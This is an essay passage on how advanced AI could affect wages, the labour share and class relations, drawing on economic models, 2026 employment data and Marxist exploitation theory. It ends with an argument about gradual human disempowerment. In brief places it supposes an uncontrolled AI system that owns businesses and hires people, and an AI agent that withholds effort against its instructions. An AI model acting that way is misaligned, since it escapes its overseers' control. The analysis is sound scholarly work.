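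In the short run, the same estimates suggest the opposite. Restrepo puts the world's total computing capacity at about 10<sup>21</sup> operations a second, based on a 2023 source, which would match only 1,000 to 100,000 brains. If replacing a worker took as much computing as a brain performs, computing would be very scarce and wages could stay high for a long time. But a machine doesn't have to imitate a brain to do a job, so this is only a weak reason to expect wages to stay high.

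### When does the labour share fall?

Workers can lose their share of income well before machines can do everything. What matters is the elasticity of substitution between people and machines, a measure of how readily employers swap one for the other when their relative cost changes. If it is above 1, economists call people and machines gross substitutes. In a standard model of production, with *M* for the quantity of machines, *L* for labour and *σ* for the elasticity:

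*machine income ÷ labour income = constant × (M ÷ L)<sup>(σ − 1)/σ</sup>*

When the elasticity σ is above 1, the exponent is positive, and the owners of machines get a growing share of income as machines multiply. When σ is below 1, the exponent is negative and the labour share rises instead. Suppose workers start with two-thirds of all income and the number of machines per worker grows a hundredfold. The labour share falls to 17 per cent if σ is 2, but rises above 99 per cent if σ is 0.5.

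Wages can rise even as labour's share of income falls. In the example with an elasticity of 2, output grows sixteenfold and the wage fourfold, so workers become much richer, but owners gain far more. Wages fall only if people and machines are closer substitutes than that. Yango calculates the threshold for a model in which AI also complements labour in the economy as a whole, and finds it is well above standard estimates of the elasticity. But those estimates are based on machines that still needed people to work alongside them, so they are weak evidence about machines that don't.

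In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) argue that people and AI are complements while AI is a tool, and that the labour share can hold up during that time. Once AI can do all the essential tasks alone, it becomes a substitute for people, and the labour share falls as AI gets cheaper. Growiec and colleagues expect a shortage of robots to protect manual workers for a time, since manual work may take longer to automate than cognitive work.

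The condition applies to the relation between people and machines, which is easy to confuse with the relation between tasks. In Korinek and Suh's model, the tasks remain strong complements throughout. A house still needs both wiring and plumbing however good robots become. But if a robot can do either job, using a machine for one no longer means the builder needs a person for the other.

### Does comparative advantage protect wages?

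Smith accepts that AI may become better than people at everything but still thinks most people could have well-paid jobs. His argument rests on comparative advantage, the principle that everyone gains when each producer concentrates on what it does best relative to the other things it could do. A venture capitalist who types faster than his secretary still employs the secretary, because typing would take time he could spend on deals.

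In Smith's main example, a certain amount of computing can provide $1,000 worth of medical care in an hour, while a human doctor can provide $200 worth. The same computing could do $2,000 worth of electrical engineering. Using it for medicine would therefore produce $1,000 less value, so the AI does the engineering and the doctor sees the patient, even though the AI is five times as productive at medicine.

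The argument from comparative advantage is sound, and the report writer's wage follows from it. A unit of computing rents for $100 because somebody else would pay that much to use it. As long as that is true, work that saves a hundredth of a unit is worth $1. Comparative advantage therefore guarantees that a person's work is worth something, but not that it is worth enough to live on. The same principle produces a wage of $1 in one case and 10 cents in the other.

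*On comparative advantage and AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that no economic law ensures enough jobs for everyone who wants one, or pay above any particular level. *Why I'm worried about job loss* likewise observes that people can keep a comparative advantage in a few leftover tasks while their wages collapse. Even the claim that people can always earn some wage assumes that employing them costs nothing beyond their pay. But employees need instructions, equipment and someone to correct their mistakes. If a report is worth 10 cents, and briefing the writer and checking the result takes 20 cents of computing, nobody will hire the writer at any wage.

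Smith's stronger claim is that scarce computing could keep wages high. Suppose somebody finds a use for computing worth $5,000 an hour, and there isn't enough computing to meet demand. The rent on computing rises to $5,000 an hour, a machine-made report now costs $50, and the writer can earn $50 an hour if readers still want reports at that price. The writer is no more productive than before, but can earn more because computing is worth more in its new use.

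Many technologists reply that computing will become too cheap for comparative advantage to matter. Smith answers that it will always matter, because a richer society demands more AI and so raises the value of its best uses "without limit". He is right that computing never becomes free as long as people have to choose how to use it, but it doesn't follow that its value keeps rising. If there is enough computing to do all the $2,000 engineering that anyone wants, the next unit goes to the $1,000 medical work and competes with the human doctor. In Restrepo's model, once machines can do all the work that growth depends on, an extra unit of computing always adds the same amount to output, so its value levels off and wages stop growing even as the economy grows. Wages can rise further only if something else, such as research, keeps making computing more productive.

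Restrepo also explains why AI wouldn't leave whole fields to people, although the typing example might suggest it would. When a very large country trades with a very small one, the large country often makes both goods, and its costs set the prices. In this comparison, the world's data centres would be the large country and human workers the small one.

Smith himself raises the most serious limit on the argument, which is that it works only when the scarce resource is something AI needs and people don't. Chips fit that description, but people also need energy and land. If owners of AI can turn more energy into more profit, they could bid up its price until other people cannot afford fuel or food. As a precedent, Smith mentions historians' belief that growing cash crops for export worsened a famine that killed millions in India in the late nineteenth century.

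Smith thinks this outcome is unlikely because computing requires chip factories as well as energy, and the cost of a factory has roughly doubled every four years. He also thinks most governments would step in before people starved. When he reposted the essay two years later, he said readers had missed how conditional its argument was. He described the real danger as AI taking up the land and energy that people need, and called for some limit on data centres. His position is much less comforting than the title suggests, because it makes high wages depend partly on a political decision.

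### What happened to the horses

Horses also had a comparative advantage, since they were better at pulling things than at anything else they could do. Tractors, lorries and cars still took over their work, and the number of horses and mules in the United States fell from nearly 26 million in 1920 to just over 3 million in 1960, according to *Horse and Mule Population In The USA*.

Smith notes that calories got cheaper over the period, so feed didn't become unaffordable, but city land for stables and the labour of looking after animals became more valuable in other uses. A horse could still pull a cart, but its work was worth less than the cost of keeping it. The comparison with people is accurate up to this point, because nothing in the economics of wages prevents a person's work from being worth less than their food and rent.

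Horses were property, so their fate depended on owners who decided how many to breed and when to send one to slaughter. People own themselves and have children for reasons that have little to do with the demand for labour. Many also own houses, savings or pensions, so they have something to live on when their wages fall, although people without such assets are closer to the horse's position. Most adults in democracies can also vote for taxes and benefits, but it is less clear how much those votes would be worth without economic power behind them.

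If wages collapsed, people would still matter to companies as customers only if they had some other income. Most people get their money from wages, and without those customers companies could sell to the owners of machines, to governments and to one another, so they might have little reason to keep ordinary people from becoming poor. A car maker would suffer if ordinary people stopped buying cars, but a company that built data centres for other companies might be barely affected.

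Horse numbers have partly recovered since 1960, because people like riding them. This suggests another way in which human work might keep its value.

### Work that people want from people

Computers have played chess better than any human since the 1990s, but audiences still watch human champions. People sometimes pay for work partly because a person did it. *On comparative advantage and AGI* gives sport, entertainment and companionship as examples. Korinek and Suh use the term "nostalgic jobs" for jobs that a society keeps for people even though machines could do them, such as those of priests, judges and lawmakers.

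In Korinek and Suh's model, if people permanently keep a large enough share of tasks for themselves, labour stays scarce and wages can keep rising after full automation becomes technically possible. This is because people spend more of their income on what machines cannot supply as machine-made goods become cheap, which is the same reason Francois gives for the past.

Human work would be easier to preserve if people chose it freely than if a government imposed it. Parents who prefer a human teacher aren't giving up anything they want by choosing one. Korinek and Suh also simulated a government that slows automation to make wages grow as fast as possible. Wages rose instead of collapsing, but the economy eventually produced only a tiny fraction of what it could have. A society would find it hard to keep accepting that loss, especially if its rivals did not.

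Restrepo doubts that the preference for human work would survive much better machines. He asks whether anyone would deny a sick child a vastly superior AI doctor because it lacks the human touch. Few parents would, but in medicine the result matters far more than who provides it. His model assumes that a machine can make up for the missing human touch with enough extra computing. But a more capable machine wouldn't satisfy a churchgoer who wants a human priest, and there is no ceiling on the wage for that kind of work.

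Nobody knows how much spending would be like this. Sport and entertainment pay a few stars very well and most performers very little. Care and teaching could employ far more people, but the appeal of a human in those jobs depends more on quality, which machines may match. Korinek and Suh also expect that people may eventually be unable to tell a robot from a person, so a market in human service would need some way to verify that workers are human.

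Francois proposes a less obvious source of work. Even perfectly obedient machines need instructions, and people change their minds about what they want. Suppose a society programs its machines in 2035 to maximise human welfare, and by 2050 it has come to care about animals just as much. People would have to find out what the machines were doing, explain it to everyone else and agree on new instructions. In a society that gives every citizen a say, this could keep many people busy. But somebody has to choose to pay them, and a ruler who doesn't want the public's opinion has no reason to. The value of this work depends on a political choice, so it cannot protect people if they lose their political power.

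### What the labour market looks like in late 2026

The clearest sign of displacement so far is among young people in office jobs. In *No Widespread Displacement*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) updated their study *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), which used monthly records from ADP, the largest payroll software provider in the United States. They compared occupations by their exposure to AI, meaning how many of their tasks it can do. In June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations was 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with less exposed ones. The gap was 15 per cent a year earlier.

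Experienced workers had no such gap, and the researchers found no widespread loss of jobs across the economy. Companies were mainly hiring fewer young people, with little sign that they were dismissing more of them. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do a task for them, while employment was flat or rising in those where people use it to help with their own work. Base pay had changed little.

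This pattern fits the theory well, since it separates AI that replaces people from AI that complements them. It is much weaker evidence that AI is the cause. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say their figures are descriptive. The gap shrinks when they account for education, some of the divergence began before AI was in wide use, and the gap is larger in the ADP data than in national surveys. But it remains when they exclude technology companies or account for interest rates and remote work, and it has kept widening long after interest rates peaked.

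French data show something similar. Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, in *Generative AI* (2026), found that since the end of 2022, permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI than in others. But fewer contracts were ending too, and companies that used AI intensively employed about as many people in total as other companies. The early effect seems to be that fewer people move in and out of jobs, with no clear fall in the number of jobs.

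If AI were shutting young people out of work altogether, their unemployment should have risen. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked for this in American survey data from June, July and August 2026, when a new class of graduates was looking for work. They found no significant rise compared with earlier summers, with older graduates or with young people who hadn't been to college. Including people who had stopped looking but still wanted a job did not change the conclusion.

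These findings can all be true. A graduate who fails to get a job as a programmer and becomes a shop manager counts towards the gap in exposed occupations but not towards unemployment. That would be a loss for the graduate, though a much smaller one than having no work. But the payroll data may exaggerate the problem, or a household survey may be too small to detect it.

There is less evidence on the labour share. Growiec and colleagues cite Minniti and others (2025), who found that AI development lowers the labour share in European regions. But the share was already declining in many countries before generative AI arrived, so the overall trend is weak evidence of AI's effect.

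None of this resembles the collapse in the models, but that is little reassurance. In Korinek and Suh's example, workers are close to their highest wage when machines can do 80 per cent of tasks, and they have lost most of it by 90 per cent. Healthy wages today therefore fit both optimistic and pessimistic predictions. A fall in the pay of experienced workers in exposed jobs would be much more informative, because it would suggest that even people with scarce skills were losing their advantage.

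For now, knowledge that nobody has written down seems to protect experienced workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment had fallen among young people in occupations that rely on textbook knowledge, and risen among experienced people in occupations that rely on practice. But experienced workers got that practice because someone hired them when they were young. If companies keep hiring fewer beginners, they will eventually run short of experts, unless machines can do the experts' work by then.

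## Does class exploitation describe the relation between people and machines?

People who fear displacement by machines often describe it in class terms. Some predict that the owners of AI will exploit everyone else, and others that the machines themselves will. In class theory, one group exploits another when it gains by taking the fruits of the other's labour, which it can do because it controls resources the other lacks. Owners who grow rich on badly paid workers may be exploiting them. But if machines do all the work, the owners have no labour to take from everyone else, so the relation is different and probably more dangerous for the people left out.

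Karl Marx, the economist John Roemer and the sociologist Erik Olin Wright explained exploitation differently. They would largely agree about a nineteenth-century cotton mill, but their theories have different implications for a factory with no workers.

### Why Marx thought machines create no value

Marx wanted to explain how employers can make a profit even when they pay the full price for everything they buy. He measured the value of a product by the labour time normally needed to make it. In *Capital Volume One* (1867), he imagined a worker who adds three shillings of value to a product in six hours, and whose food and other necessities also cost three shillings a day. If the worker stopped after six hours, the employer would gain nothing. But the employer has bought the use of the whole day, so the worker works twelve hours and adds six shillings. The employer pays three shillings in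 wages and keeps the other three, which Marx called surplus value.

In Marx's view, a machine cannot add more value to its products than it costs. If a machine costs £1,000 and wears out in 1,000 days, it passes on £1 of its value to each day's product. By the time it is scrap, its owner has recovered only £1,000. Marx therefore called money spent on machines and materials constant capital, because its value stays the same in production. He called money spent on wages variable capital, because its value increases.

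Employers still have good reasons to buy machines. The first firm with a better machine has lower costs than its rivals and makes extra profit until they catch up. Machines also make food and clothing cheaper, so workers need less of the day to cover their keep and the employer gets more of it. But Marx saw a contradiction, because machines increase the surplus from each worker while reducing the number of workers who supply it. If 24 workers each provide one hour of surplus labour a day, the employer gets 24 hours. If machines replace 22 of them, the remaining two would each have to work twelve unpaid hours a day to provide as much.

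Marx's account is weak where it treats the worker and the machine differently. He says a worker is profitable because keeping him for a day can cost less than the value he adds in that day. But an engine can also cost less to build and fuel than its work is worth. Marx mentions a steam plough that does as much in an hour, for threepence, as 66 men do for 15 shillings. He replies that once every farmer has a steam plough, the price of ploughing falls and the saving goes to the buyers. This explains competition between owners of machines well, but it doesn't explain why competition between employers fails to pass the workers' surplus on to buyers in the same way.

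### What if the workers left with their share?

Roemer wanted a theory of exploitation that didn't rely on measuring value in labour time. He asked what would happen if a group of people withdrew from the economy and took some property with them. As Roemer (1992), in *Second Thoughts on Property Relations and Exploitation*, restates his definition, the rest of society exploits a group if three things are true:

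- The group would be better off if it withdrew with an equal share per head of society's productive property.
- Everyone else would be worse off if they withdrew with their own equal share.
- Everyone else would be worse off if the group withdrew with only the property it already has.

In Roemer's example, Andrea owns a big machine and Bob owns a small one. Bob could feed himself with his own machine, but he can earn the same living in fewer hours by working on Andrea's. He takes the job, and Andrea lives on the profit. Nobody forces Bob to do this, and both gain. Roemer still considers Bob exploited, provided it was unjust for Andrea to have the bigger machine in the first place.

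*The Status of the Political in the Concept of Class Structure* (Wright, 1981) gives an example that shows why the definition needs something like the condition about leaving with only one's own property. A rich island and a poor island have never had any contact. If all the property on both islands were shared equally, the poor islanders would gain and the rich islanders would lose. But the rich islanders do not live off the poor ones, and would lose nothing if the poor islanders left with their own property. Roemer first excluded such cases by requiring exploiters to dominate the people they exploit. His later definition instead requires that exploiters lose something when those people leave.

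Roemer cared more about property than about labour. In an earlier essay, *Should Marxists be Interested in Exploitation?* (1985), he proposed replacing the idea of an unequal exchange of labour with "the distributional consequences of an unjust inequality" in productive property. A follower of Roemer could therefore condemn a fully automated economy even if it had no exploited workers. Their case would depend on whether the owners had a fair claim to their machines, and an owner who had built them with honestly earned savings could defend that claim.

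### Do the exploiters need the exploited?

Wright gave the most useful test for the comparison with machines. Wright (2000), in *Class, Exploitation and Economic Rents*, sets out three criteria:

- **Inverse interdependent welfare:** the exploiters are better off because the exploited are worse off.
- **Exclusion:** this depends on keeping the exploited away from productive resources, such as land or factories.
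- **Appropriation:** keeping them away benefits the exploiters because it allows them to take the fruits of the exploited people's labour.

Wright calls a relation nonexploitative economic oppression when one group gains by shutting another out of resources but makes no use of its labour. He distinguishes this from exploitation by asking what would happen if the disadvantaged group disappeared. He developed this question in an argument with another sociologist, Aage Sørensen, over whether workers on union wages exploit the unemployed. High wages may well keep some people out of work. But if the unemployed emigrated, the employed workers would if anything be better off, because fewer people would be competing for their jobs. Wright concludes that the unemployed in this case may be oppressed but are not exploited.

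Exploiters, by contrast, lose when the exploited disappear, and this gives even very poor people some power. Marx quotes a cotton magnate named Ashworth, who complained that a labourer who lays down his spade makes eighteen pence worth of capital useless, while a worker who leaves the mill makes £100,000 worth useless. An employer like Ashworth has to keep people at work, but they control how hard they work. According to Wright, employers therefore have to pay for supervision and punishment, and workers' ability to impose these costs is a form of power. Employers can also try to win workers over. In *Foundations of a Neo-Marxist Class Analysis*, Wright predicts that when rulers need people's work, their ideology will take some account of the workers' interests because it has to persuade them, whereas when rulers only want people out of the way, it mainly serves to ease their own consciences.

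Wright's main historical example contrasts European settlers in Southern Africa with those in North America. Both groups took land from indigenous people and gained by doing so. Settlers in Southern Africa then relied on the same people to work on farms and later in mines, while those in North America generally did not use Native Americans' labour. Wright argues that this is why North American settlers could respond to resistance with genocide. He recalls the settlers' saying that the only good Indian was a dead one, and points out that nobody says this about workers or slaves, because employers and slave owners depend on living ones.

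Sørensen objected that the settlers caused bitter conflict in either case, so it was unclear what the labour criterion added. Wright answers that it helps explain how such a conflict can end, because people who need each other have to keep dealing with each other, however much they fight.

The contrast is a little too neat as history. Many North American fur traders depended on Native trappers, so they had a reason to keep the peace that farmers did not have. This supports Wright's mechanism but complicates his geographical contrast. German South West Africa, now Namibia, is a harder case. Colonial troops killed most of the Herero people there between 1904 and 1908, even though many settlers wanted them as workers. People have a reason to keep alive those they need, but fear, hatred or a general's ambition can outweigh it. Wright's distinction is therefore better treated as a claim about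 incentives than as a rule about what rulers do.

### From exploitation to exclusion

A small example shows how automation changes the relation between owners and workers. Suppose they together produce 100 a year, and the owners pay the workers 50 and keep 50. If the workers vanished, the owners could run a few of the machines themselves and make 20, so they would lose 30.

That loss measures how much the owners need the workers. It also leaves room for bargaining. The owners would rather raise the workers' pay than do without them, until total pay reaches 80. At that point the owners would have 20 left, which is what they could make alone.

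Now suppose the machines improve so that the owners can make more by themselves, while the total stays at 100.

| Owners could make alone | Effect on owners if workers paid 50 vanish | Most the owners would pay |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | lose 30 | 80 |
| 40 | lose 10 | 60 |
| 50 | no change | 50 |
| 80 | gain 30 | 20 |
| 100 | gain 50 | 0 |

The workers have done nothing differently, but they lose their bargaining power because the owners have a better alternative. With full automation, the owners make 100 alone, stop paying wages, and lose nothing if the former workers vanish. They now exclude the workers instead of exploiting them. If a government taxes the owners to give everyone else the 50 they used to earn, the owners would even gain financially from those people's disappearance, though that doesn't mean they would want it.

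Roemer's test gives a similar result. Suppose there are 10 owners and 90 other people. After full automation, if the 90 left with nine-tenths of the machines, their income would rise from 0 to 90 and the owners' would fall from 100 to 10. But if the 90 left with only what they already own, the owners would lose nothing, so by Roemer's definition the owners are not exploiting anybody. Yet inequality has grown, from an even split of income to one in which the owners have everything. Judged by exploitation alone, this change would count as an improvement.

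For simplicity, the example assumes that people add nothing once machines can do every job, but the argument from comparative advantage suggests that they would still add something. If owners can make 100 alone and 101 with human help, there is still a little exploitation, but the owners would lose at most 1 without that help. This is a good reason to ask how large the loss would be, because knowing only whether exploitation exists leaves out most of what has changed.

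### What happens to profit when nobody works?

A Marxist might expect full automation to ruin the owners too, because they would have replaced the source of their own profits. Song (2026), in *AGI and the Limits of Value Production*, turns this idea into a model. Its main equation is:

*s = (φ − w)(1 − α)L*

Here *s* is total surplus value, *φ* is the value that a unit of human labour creates, *w* is its wage, *L* is the total work to be done, and *α* is the share of that work that AGI has taken over, which leaves 1 − *α* for people. If *α* rises to 1, no human labour is left and surplus value falls to zero, however large the gap between *φ* and *w*.

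The profit rate is surplus value divided by all the capital owners have invested, including wages, machines and other equipment. It also falls to zero, because owners still have to pay for equipment when no workers are left. Song illustrates this with made-up numbers in which total work grows by 1 per cent per period and AGI becomes as cheap as a worker after about 31 periods.

| Period | Work done by AGI | Human labour | Surplus value | Profit rate |
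|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100 | 120 | 86% |
| 31 | 16% | 114 | 137 | 78% |
| 35 | 65% | 50 | 60 | 44% |
| 40 | 88% | 18 | 22 | 25% |
| 49 | 99% | 1.6 | 2.0 | 5% |

Human labour grows at first because new work appears faster than AGI takes over the old. It then falls by more than half in about four periods. Song also distinguishes the work AGI could do from the work companies use it for. In this example, AGI can do 99 per cent of the work about nine periods before companies use it for that much.

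The model is a clear statement of what follows from Marx's premise, but it provides no support for the premise. Song assumes that only human labour creates new value. To see how much depends on this, write *φ<sub>A</sub>* for the value a machine creates when it does a unit of work and *m* for what the machine costs. The equation then has a second term:

*s = (φ − w)(1 − α)L + (φ<sub>A</sub> − m)αL*

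Marx and Song hold that a machine passes on only its own cost, so φ<sub>A</sub> equals m and the new term disappears. In Song's starting figures, there are 100 units of work, and a worker costs 1 and creates 2.2 in value. If a machine also created 2.2 for each unit but cost 0.2, surplus value after full automation would be 200, whereas Song's equation gives 0. Each result follows from an assumption about what machines do, so the mathematics alone can't show which is right.

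### Is labour the only thing that owners exploit?

The generalised commodity exploitation theorem, from the early 1980s, makes Marx's premise harder to defend. Marxist economists had proved that, in a standard model, profits are positive exactly when workers are exploited, and many took this as proof that labour is the source of profit. Roemer and the economists Samuel Bowles and Herbert Gintis then showed that the same result holds for any basic input, meaning one used directly or indirectly to make everything else. Yoshihara and Veneziani (2011), in *Exploitation of Labour and Exploitation of Commodities*, call the theorem one of the most devastating criticisms of the standard approach.

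Suppose a farm uses four tonnes of corn as seed and feeds four workers one tonne each for a year. It harvests ten tonnes, which leaves two for the owner. After replacing the seed, the four years of work have produced six tonnes, so each tonne took two-thirds of a year. The workers received food that took about 2.7 years of work to produce, less than the four years they worked, so they are exploited by the standard definition.

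The calculation can also be done in corn. The farm used eight tonnes of corn, as seed and food, to produce ten, so each tonne took only 0.8 tonnes to produce. By the same reasoning, the owner exploits the corn, though nobody thinks corn is a victim. Doing the calculation with steel or electricity in a modern economy could give the same kind of answer. It only shows that the farm produces more than it uses up, which a farm run by machines could also do.

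Yoshihara and Veneziani try to restore labour's special place by treating exploitation as a relation between people. They add up all the labour done in a year and credit it to people in proportion to their incomes. On the farm, the workers receive four of the six tonnes of net income, so they get credit for two-thirds of the four years of labour, or about 2.7 years. The owner did no work and gets credit for the other 1.3. Under this definition, positive profits still coincide with the exploitation of workers but not with the "exploitation" of corn, because somebody can contribute corn and get nothing in return even in an economy with no profits.

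This is a reasonable answer for economies like the present one. But the model assumes that people cannot produce anything without labour, and full automation would change that. On a farm with no workers, there is no labour to divide up, so the definition would not count anyone as exploited even if the owner kept the whole harvest while the neighbours starved.

Even someone who accepts Marx's premise has little reason to expect the machines' owners to become poor. Song warns that vanishing surplus value could bring stagnation or a systemic crisis, and recommends measures such as wage subsidies and slower adoption of AGI. But value in this theory means labour time, so it can vanish while goods remain plentiful. Marx says that land, wind and water pass no value to a product because nobody's labour made them, yet landowners have lived very well from land. A machine built entirely by other machines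 would be in much the same position, and its owner could have food, houses and armies that had no value in Marx's sense. The economic models in which nearly all income goes to the owners of computers are therefore compatible with Song's equation, because they measure output in goods rather than labour time.

Marx may not have expected automation to go that far. Liu (2025), in *What is the Future of Work in the Generative AI Era?*, reads him as thinking high technological unemployment unlikely under capitalism, because displaced workers become so cheap that employers find ways to use them. The earlier economist David Ricardo took the danger of lasting unemployment more seriously. Marx gave examples of cheap labour holding machines back. English employers ignored an American stone-breaking machine because the men who broke stones earned so little, and some used women instead of horses to haul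 canal boats because the women cost less. Liu adds that Marx's prediction has been correct so far. However, the prediction holds only while people can survive on less than a machine costs.

### Could a machine count as a worker?

Some Marxists reject the premise that only humans can create value. *Inhuman Power* (2019), by Nick Dyer-Witheford, Atle Mikkola Kjøsen and James Steinhoff, argues that AGI could in principle do labour in Marx's sense and create value. In that case surplus value would not disappear with the last human worker, and capitalism could continue without people. Liu cites the book for the related possibility that AI that needed no human labour could make the human species redundant.

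The argument has some force, because Marx distinguished labour from the action of a tool by saying that labour is general and purposeful. He points out that a spinner can retrain as a joiner and still add value by a day's work, whereas a spinning machine can only spin. An AGI could switch from accounting to chemistry more easily than any person. If general ability makes labour special, it is hard to see why only humans could perform labour.

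The best reply is that machines don't sell their labour. Marx wrote that capitalism rests on workers selling their ability to work as a commodity, but a company buys a machine outright and pays it no wage, and the machine has no household to support. One could answer that AGI systems might someday own themselves and sell their services. Unless they do, the closest comparison is a slave, and Marxists have never doubted that slave owners exploit slaves. So being property may keep a machine out of Marx's account of wages, but it doesn't by itself show that nobody exploits the machine.

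### Do owners exploit workers by means of machines?

Class theory best fits the present when it describes owners using machines to get more from workers they still need. Marx described machinery as the most powerful weapon against strikes. He quoted James Nasmyth, the inventor of the steam hammer, who introduced self-acting machine tools after engineers went on strike in 1851. Boys could supervise the new tools, so Nasmyth cut the number of men he employed from 1,500 to 750 and increased his profits considerably. Marx blamed the owners for this use of machines. He wrote that it took workers time and experience to learn to distinguish machinery from capital's use of it, and to direct their attacks at that use.

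AI could make exploitation worse before it makes workers unnecessary. Wright explains that employers often pay more than the lowest wage a worker would accept, because they cannot watch everyone. Suppose a warehouse pays $20 an hour to a worker who could earn $15 elsewhere. The worker is less likely to risk being caught slacking, because being fired would mean losing $5 an hour. Wright counts this extra pay as something workers win through their ability to hold back effort. If software can track every movement cheaply, the warehouse no longer needs the extra $5 to deter slacking and can cut it. Workers would then have lost a means of resistance, even though the warehouse still needs them.

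AI also raises a question that cotton mills did not, which is whether the people whose work trained the machines are exploited. Companies have trained their models on text and images that people made, and Liu mentions low-paid workers in developing countries who help to train them. It is natural to call this exploitation, especially of the people who do the training work. Once trained, though, a model would still run if every writer whose books went into it disappeared tomorrow. Marx observed that modern industry makes the product of past labour work "gratuitously, like the forces of Nature". Owners can have gained from people's labour and no longer need the people. They would owe those people something, perhaps a great deal, but the debt would not give those people a way to collect it. Writers are in a better position if companies keep needing new human work to improve their models, because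 writers can then withhold it.

### Do people exploit machines?

Machines already do a great deal of work for people and receive only power and repairs in return. That is not enough to meet Wright's criteria for exploitation, which require the exploited to be worse off. A tractor cannot be worse off, because nothing is good or bad for it. Nothing is good or bad for electricity either, so no one worries about it even though an economist can calculate its "exploitation."

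The answer could change for a machine that had interests, meaning that its existence could go well or badly for it. Intelligence alone wouldn't show that a machine had interests. A person can thwart a program that is pursuing a goal, but it isn't clear that this is bad for the program in the way that hunger is bad for a horse. Disobedience wouldn't show it either. Wright says that exploitation is always precarious because human beings are "conscious agents, not robots" and keep control over their own effort. An AI agent that did less than its instructions required would also have control over its effort, but it might still have no welfare to harm.

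If machines had interests, Wiener's comparison with slavery, which he made to discuss wages, would become a moral one. Owners would decide what the machines did, how long they ran and whether they continued to exist. In Wright's analysis, exploiters depend on those they exploit, so a society that lived entirely on the labour of machines would be in the position of Ashworth with his idle mill. This dependence would give the machines power, but they could use it only if they could refuse to work, which has nothing to do with whether they suffer. Čapek's robots have both a grievance and the ability to refuse, but a real machine could have either one without the other.

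### Could machines exploit people?

Machines would exploit people only if they gained from human labour. An AI system that nobody controls could do so if it had its own money, owned a chain of repair workshops, hired people to do the manual work, and spent the profit on more computers. It would shut people out of productive property and take part of what they make. The repair workers would have the same complaint against it as against a human employer, and it seems reasonable to count the resources it gains for its goals as a benefit to it. A strict reader might still say that a system without feelings cannot be an exploiter, because Wright's criteria refer to the exploiters' material welfare.

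The workers would also have the same power. Without them, the system would lose its workshops, so it would have a reason to keep the workers alive, healthy and fairly cooperative. Butler's early machines have a similar reason, because they need people to fuel and repair them. The workers would hold this position until robots could do the repairs for less.

Many warnings about AI combine the predictions that machines will exploit humanity and that they will have no use for it. Both could come true, but not at the same time, because machines can exploit people only while people have something the machines need. That puts people in a much stronger position than if they were unnecessary.

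In most cases that look like exploitation by machines today, an owner profits from the machine. A delivery driver may take every instruction from an app and never speak to a manager, but the app's operator keeps the profit. If the operator replaced the software with a human dispatcher, the driver would have the same complaint about pay.

### Owners who shut everyone else out

Full automation under private ownership comes closest to Wright's nonexploitative economic oppression. Marx described part of it when he wrote that a machine makes the worker whose skill it replaces "unsaleable", like paper money that a government has withdrawn. He was thinking of English hand-loom weavers, many of whom starved over several decades. Their fate did not become everyone's because employers could still use most other workers.

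The owners in a fully automated economy would hardly be capitalists in Wright's sense. His capitalist owns machines, hires people to use them and keeps the profit. An owner who hires nobody is more like the North American settler, who wanted the land but did not need the people living on it.

But a large gap between rich and poor isn't always oppression, as the two islands show. Suppose the owners build their machines on empty desert, power them with solar panels that nobody else would have built, and leave everyone else to farm and trade as before. Other people would gain from a share of the machines, but the owners have taken nothing those people were using, which is close to the case of the rich island. If the owners instead buy up farmland, water and fuel until other people can't afford to eat, they gain directly from those people's loss. Smith's worry that AI could outbid people for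 energy and land is therefore the main reason to think that automated wealth would be oppressive. Wright might call both cases oppressive, because his test for conflicting interests is whether redistributing property would help one side and hurt the other. But any unequal ownership of useful things meets that test, so it doesn't distinguish being poor from being pushed off one's land.

The language of exploitation could even be used against the people who are shut out. Sørensen defined exploitation as an advantage from owning something that brings in more than it would under perfect competition, at the expense of those who don't own it. According to Wright, this definition makes people on welfare an exploiting class. Wright raises a similar problem for a simple version of Roemer's test. Healthy people might be better off if they withdrew with their own property and stopped supporting disabled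 people, so the test would count disabled people as exploiters. Wright and Roemer both treat such results as a sign that the definition is incomplete. In an economy where most people lived on taxes from automated companies, an owner could use the same reasoning to call most of humanity parasites, as Čapek's robots do in their manifesto.

Class theory was partly meant to tell workers what they could do about their position, which depends on whether they are exploited or excluded. Exploited workers can strike because the owner loses money every day they stay at home, but owners lose nothing when people they have shut out do the same. To get a share of what the machines produce, excluded people would need property of their own, a government willing to tax the owners, or some other way to make the owners lose by excluding them.

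## What happens to people's political power when their work is not needed?

In a democracy, people who lost their wages to machines could still vote, since no democracy today requires voters to have a job. They could elect a government that taxed the owners of the machines and shared out the money. But several recent writers think their votes would lose power. They argue that governments respect voters partly because they need voters' work, taxes and military service, so a government that could get all three from machines would have less reason to listen. The history of oil states, strikes, mass armies and serfdom supports only part of this argument.

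### Control that nobody exercises on purpose

The fullest version of the argument comes from Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They make six claims:

1. Large systems such as economies and governments now give people roughly what they want, but nothing guarantees that this will continue.
2. People keep these systems in line in two ways. They act on them explicitly, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and they influence them implicitly, because the systems cannot run without human work and thought.
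3. If the systems come to need people less, both kinds of influence weaken, and the results may drift away from what people want.
4. Where a system already rewards results that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. The systems affect one another, so a failure in one can make the others worse.
6. If several of them go wrong together, people will probably end up disempowered, and perhaps unable to keep themselves alive.

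Most of the argument depends on the second claim's distinction between explicit control and implicit alignment. Explicit control is what people do deliberately to change a system, such as voting, boycotting a company or going on strike. Implicit alignment is the good treatment people get without asking for it, because the system relies on them. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of a cup of coffee. Farmers, shippers and baristas supply it to earn money, and customers can buy it because they earn money too, so nobody has to plan for the customers' welfare. Similarly, a finance minister who cares only about revenue still has a reason to keep people healthy and educated, since they will then pay more tax.

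Implicit alignment also protects explicit control. An election changes the government only if officials count the votes honestly and soldiers refuse to keep the loser in office. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners sent tanks into Moscow to reverse the country's political reforms, but an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. Obedient machines would have given the plotters no such trouble. (Engineers could build machines that refuse illegal orders, but they would have to do it before anyone gave the order.)

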